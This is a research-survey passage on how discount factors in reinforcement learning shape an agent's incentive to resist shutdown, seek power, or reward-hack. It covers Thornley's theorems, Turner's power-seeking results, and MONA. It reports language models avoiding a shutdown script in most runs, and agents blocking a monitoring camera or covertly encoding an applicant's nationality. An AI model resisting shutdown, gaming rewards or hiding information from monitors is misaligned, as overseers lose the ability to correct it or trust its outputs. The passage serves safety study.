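Leaving out the discount is safe here because developers cap the length of an answer. The cap makes every policy proper, so the undiscounted Bellman operator contracts in a weighted sup norm, as in any task with a fixed number of steps. For this to hold, the state has to include the number of steps left. Zhang and colleagues had to add the step number to their robots' observations, but a language model's text already determines how many tokens it has used. The cap guarantees finite values and a unique solution, but a neural network may still fail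 to find that solution.

The variance argument for a discount is also weaker in this setting. A robot's return adds up hundreds of noisy rewards, and γ gives the later ones less weight. If an answer has a single reward at the end, there is no such sum, and a discount only makes the reward smaller for earlier tokens.

One clear use of a discount here is to favour short answers, as *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* does. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and a model can either write 2,000 tokens and be right 80 per cent of the time, or write 6,000 and be right 95 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.9999, the short answer is worth 0.65 and the long one 0.52. With γ = 0.99999, they are worth 0.78 and 0.89. The two are worth the same at about γ = 0.99996. If a wrong answer scored −1 instead of 0, the same discount would make a long wrong answer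 better than a short one.

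## What discounting implies for how far ahead an agent plans

An agent with a discount factor below one will give up only a limited amount of reward now for later rewards, however long those last. Suppose it earns 1 per step, and someone will switch it off after the present step unless it prevents this. The most it will give up now to keep running is the value of its future rewards, γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). If the switch-off is 100 steps away, the rewards it would lose are worth only γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ).

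| γ | Highest price to prevent a switch-off after this step | Highest price to prevent a switch-off 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 36.6 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 905 |

An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will accept any finite one-time loss of reward to avoid shutdown, because shutdown lowers that average from 1 to 0 and a one-time loss does not change it.

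The amounts of reward an agent will give up to keep running depend on running being worth more to it than being off. If running gives the agent a reward of −1 per step, it will give up the same amounts to be switched off.

Lowering γ reduces the one-time sacrifice an agent will make to avoid being switched off much more than the sacrifice it will make at every step. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step while running, but must give up c of it in each step to still be running in the next. Always giving up c is worth (1 − c)/(1 − γ) and never doing so is worth 1, so the agent gives up c whenever c is below γ. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 divides the largest one-time sacrifice it will make by eleven, but lowers the largest per-step sacrifice only from 0.99 to 0.9. If preventing the switch-off requires no sacrifice, an agent with any γ above 0 will prevent it.

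### Patience and the shutdown button

Thornley (2024) proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that patience makes agents harder to shut down. The proof covers a wider class of agents than those that maximize discounted reward. The shutdown problem is to design agents that shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

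In the setting of the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing, which makes it less likely, or try to cause it, which makes it more likely. An agent that prefers the button to remain unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six conditions for this result:

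1. The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive.
3. It prefers a higher chance of the better prospect.
4. It does not mind if probability shifts between prospects that it finds equally good.
5. It predicts what it would choose at the next step after each action, and uses these predictions to compare the actions now.
6. It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

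An agent that maximizes expected discounted reward meets all six, provided that tampering does not itself change the reward. At γ = 0.99, the agent in the table gains a tenth of 99, or 9.9, in expected discounted reward by lowering the chance of a shutdown after this step from 50 to 40 per cent.

Thornley's second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. According to the third, agents patient enough to be useful will accept losses early on to prevent or cause a pressing later, and more patient agents will accept larger losses. The last column of the table shows this for discounted agents.

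Lowering γ to avoid the problem also makes the agent reject some useful long-term improvements, because a gain of 1 per step for ever, starting at the next step, is worth only γ/(1 − γ) now. With γ = 0.9 that is 9, so the agent will not give up a reward of 10 now to get it.

In these theorems, patience is a property of the agent's preferences. Thornley models an agent after training, so the training algorithm's discount factor is not part of the model.

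### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study which actions are optimal for most reward functions in a given environment. They define a state's power as the best discounted value the agent can get from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. They leave out the state's own reward and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, which keeps the result finite as γ approaches one. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A terminal state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can stay, or leave for a second state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

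An example with the same random rewards shows how γ matters. An agent can switch itself off, and then collects the reward of the "off" state for ever. Or it can enter a corridor, which leads to nine rooms, and stay in whichever room it likes best. Switching off is optimal if its reward is higher than

(1 − γ) × (reward of the corridor) + γ × (reward of the best room).

The best of nine rooms has an average reward of 0.9 and the corridor 0.5, so the probability that switching off is optimal is 1 − 0.5(1 − γ) − 0.9γ = 0.5 − 0.4γ. This probability falls from 50 per cent at γ = 0 to 14 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 10 per cent at γ = 1, because an agent that looks only one step ahead compares "off" with the corridor, while a patient one compares it with all nine rooms.

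Turner and colleagues take any reward function, consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action, so they do not need uniform rewards. Some of their results hold for every γ. For example, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second. Environments rarely have this exact symmetry. Their result about shutdown needs less symmetry, but it applies to agents that maximize average reward. A terminal state is one of many resting states, and such agents tend not to end up in any particular one, so they tend to avoid shutdown.

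For γ close to one, Turner and colleagues prove that the ranking of actions by power is the same as at γ = 1, but they only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources. The thresholds behind Blackwell optimality extend some average-reward results to discounted agents. A finite process has finitely many ways to reassign its rewards, so some γ below one, possibly extremely close to it, makes a discounted agent stay on under every reassignment where staying on gives a strictly higher long-run average reward.

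A small γ does not entirely remove the tendency to seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that optimal policies might tend to accumulate short-term power if they are short-sighted and long-term power if they are Blackwell optimal.

### Ideal agents and trained ones

The two sets of theorems describe agents with coherent preferences or optimal policies, and trained programs may have neither. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in large environments. But they argue that researchers try to bring learned policies closer to the optimum, and they expect their main conclusions to generalize.

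The arithmetic partly supports this reply, because an agent does not have to value the future exactly. If staying on is worth 99 and preventing shutdown means giving up 1, an agent that undervalues the future by a factor of ten will still prevent the shutdown. But the agent does have to take the switch into account. Thornley gives MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, as an example of an agent that does not. MuZero does not know that people can shut it down and could not stop them, so its patience makes no difference.

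Thornley uses the theorems' conditions as a checklist. To be sure that an agent will leave the shutdown button alone, a designer must be sure that it violates at least one of them. The designer needs a condition that a useful agent can violate and whose violation helps keep the agent shutdownable. Thornley finds none that clearly meets both requirements at first sight.

Thorstad points out that some natural responses reject the sixth condition, and that preferences can depend on a request. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds in the street, but drops it when told to. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until somebody asks it to stop, and loses 1 per step if it keeps running after that. Once asked, it would give up some reward in order to stop, and it would give up more if γ were higher, because a higher γ strengthens whatever preference the agent has about shutdown.

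A similar objection applies to how Turner and colleagues count reward functions, since designers do not pick reward functions at random. They concede this but add that it may be hard to find reward functions without the bad incentive. Thorstad argues that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and that a catastrophe would set back many of them.

Some evidence comes from current language models. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rates fell to 2 per cent for o3, 0 for GPT-5 and 72 for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that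 three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the prompt explained how to shut down. Thorstad objects that this was one study of one task, that nothing harmful was at stake, and that most of the remaining resistance came from a single model.

The experiment also provides little evidence about patience, because the models had instructions to finish a list and the next problem was only a few steps away. Even an agent with a short horizon might have carried on.

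### Training that looks one step ahead

An agent with γ = 0 would give up no reward to stay on, which suggests short-sighted training as a safety measure. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, proposes a version that does not make the agent useless. Training optimizes each action only for its own reward, which the paper equates with γ = 0. An overseer adds approval to this reward based on how useful it judges the action will be later. The agent's foresight therefore comes from the overseer's judgement and not from the results of its actions.

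The target is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designer would not want. MONA addresses hacks that need several steps, where an early action pays off only through a later one. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments:

| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests, then code that must pass them | Writes trivially easy tests and poor code | Lower measured reward, but better code on separate tests |
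| A language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the rewritten text | Hides the nationality in the wording | Decides without the nationality |
| An agent pushes one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it sees this | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes | Pushes in one box |

In the loan task, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, and both the ordinary agent and the MONA agent learned to avoid the penalty almost completely. Changing only the nationality in the application greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not affect the MONA agent's.

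The box-task experiments also varied the number of steps that training looked ahead. With accurate approval, a horizon of one step produced the intended behaviour, and longer horizons led the agent to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good performance without reward hacking.

The short horizon protects against hacking only if the approval does not depend on outcomes. Suppose the approval for an action equals γ times the expected optimal value of the next state. The one-step reward is then r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), and the action that maximizes it is the one a fully patient agent would choose. Farquhar and colleagues saw a similar effect when they computed the approval by having a frozen copy of a model complete the task and scoring its decision. The loan agent again learned to covertly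 pass on the nationality, this time through the tone of its summary.

MONA will almost always earn a lower measured reward than ordinary training. A lower measured reward can go with better work, as in the test-writing task, but the agent also misses good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee. The paper's example is a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, that top players at first thought was a mistake. MONA does not prevent hacks that need only a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems.

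In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) returned to the box task. In the original team's released data, a neural network hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of cases under ordinary training. Under MONA it never did, and it behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent of cases. Heath then replaced the exact approval signal with one learned from examples. The best run showed no hacking, but only 11.9 per cent intended behaviour. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that mostly fails at the task has had little opportunity to learn the hack, so this result does not yet show that learned approval is safe.

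### When selection rewards foresight

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that setting γ = 0 does not guarantee a short-sighted learner. In one of its tests, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next step's reward by 1. Always cooperating gives a reward of 0 per step, and always defecting gives −1/2. An agent with γ above 1/2 should cooperate, and one with γ = 0 should defect.

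Learners with γ = 0 defected when they trained alone. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners then cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Cooperating raises a learner's reward one step later, so population-based training tends to copy learners that cooperate, even though their own updates don't take that later reward into account.

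One remedy was to move the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to the next learner in that copy. This reduced cooperation almost to its original level, though it still reached 20 per cent in some runs with small populations and very frequent replacement. The remedy did not work in a simulated news service whose recommendations changed its users' interests. There, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also caused larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. A developer who trains with γ = 0 but keeps the versions with the best long-run results is running an outer process of this kind.

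Q-learning failed the test even without an outer process. With γ = 0 and random actions in a tenth of the steps, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The agent could not observe its own previous action, which determined part of its reward. In its experience, each action therefore mostly followed the same action, so cooperating and defecting seemed about equally good. If the table had contained a separate row for each previous action, the convergence theorem would have applied, and defecting would have scored 1/2 more in each row.

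### The discount in training and the horizon of the policy

The γ used in training is not the same as the horizon over which the trained policy acts. Even the training horizon can differ from what γ suggests. For example, Heath's program sets γ to 1 and limits the horizon by cutting episodes into pieces of one or four steps. A third quantity is the length of task that a model can complete, which the research group METR measures by the time skilled people need. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* put this length at roughly 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. That figure is noisy and, as Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, refers to 50 per cent success on software tasks.

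The convergence theorems for tabular Q-learning tie the policy's horizon to γ, because the greedy policy becomes optimal for the training γ in every state. In any state where the agent can keep earning a reward of 1 per step, starting on the next step, by taking an immediate penalty, it will therefore accept a penalty of up to γ/(1 − γ).

The theorems do not cover neural networks, and in a situation that training never included, a network's output depends on how it generalizes. Even if it behaves perfectly in training, its horizon can remain undetermined. In the two-choice example, going right is best for every γ above 0.841. A network that has learned to go right may behave elsewhere like an agent with γ = 0.85, which would give up at most 5.7 units of reward to stay on, or like one with γ = 0.999, which would give up as much as 999. Both earn the same reward in training, so training does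 not favour the first, even if the programmer set γ to 0.85.

The same uncertainty applies to language models trained without γ. The cap on answer length limits the training horizon, but it does not determine how the model will act in a task that lasts days.

A direct test would train one network at several values of γ and offer each version a payment to stay on, in new situations. The available evidence is less direct. Surveys of language models' time preferences record their answers to hypothetical choices. Farquhar and colleagues note that short-sighted training can produce policies that work over longer periods, just as models trained to predict the next token write coherent paragraphs. They also warn that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning gives for multi-step hacks. A model could still pursue such hacks because of a character it acquired in some other way.

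An accident in the loan experiment shows how much earlier training can matter. In one run the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning the applicant's nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still did not mention it and kept hiding it in the wording. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, and that this tendency shaped what it learned.
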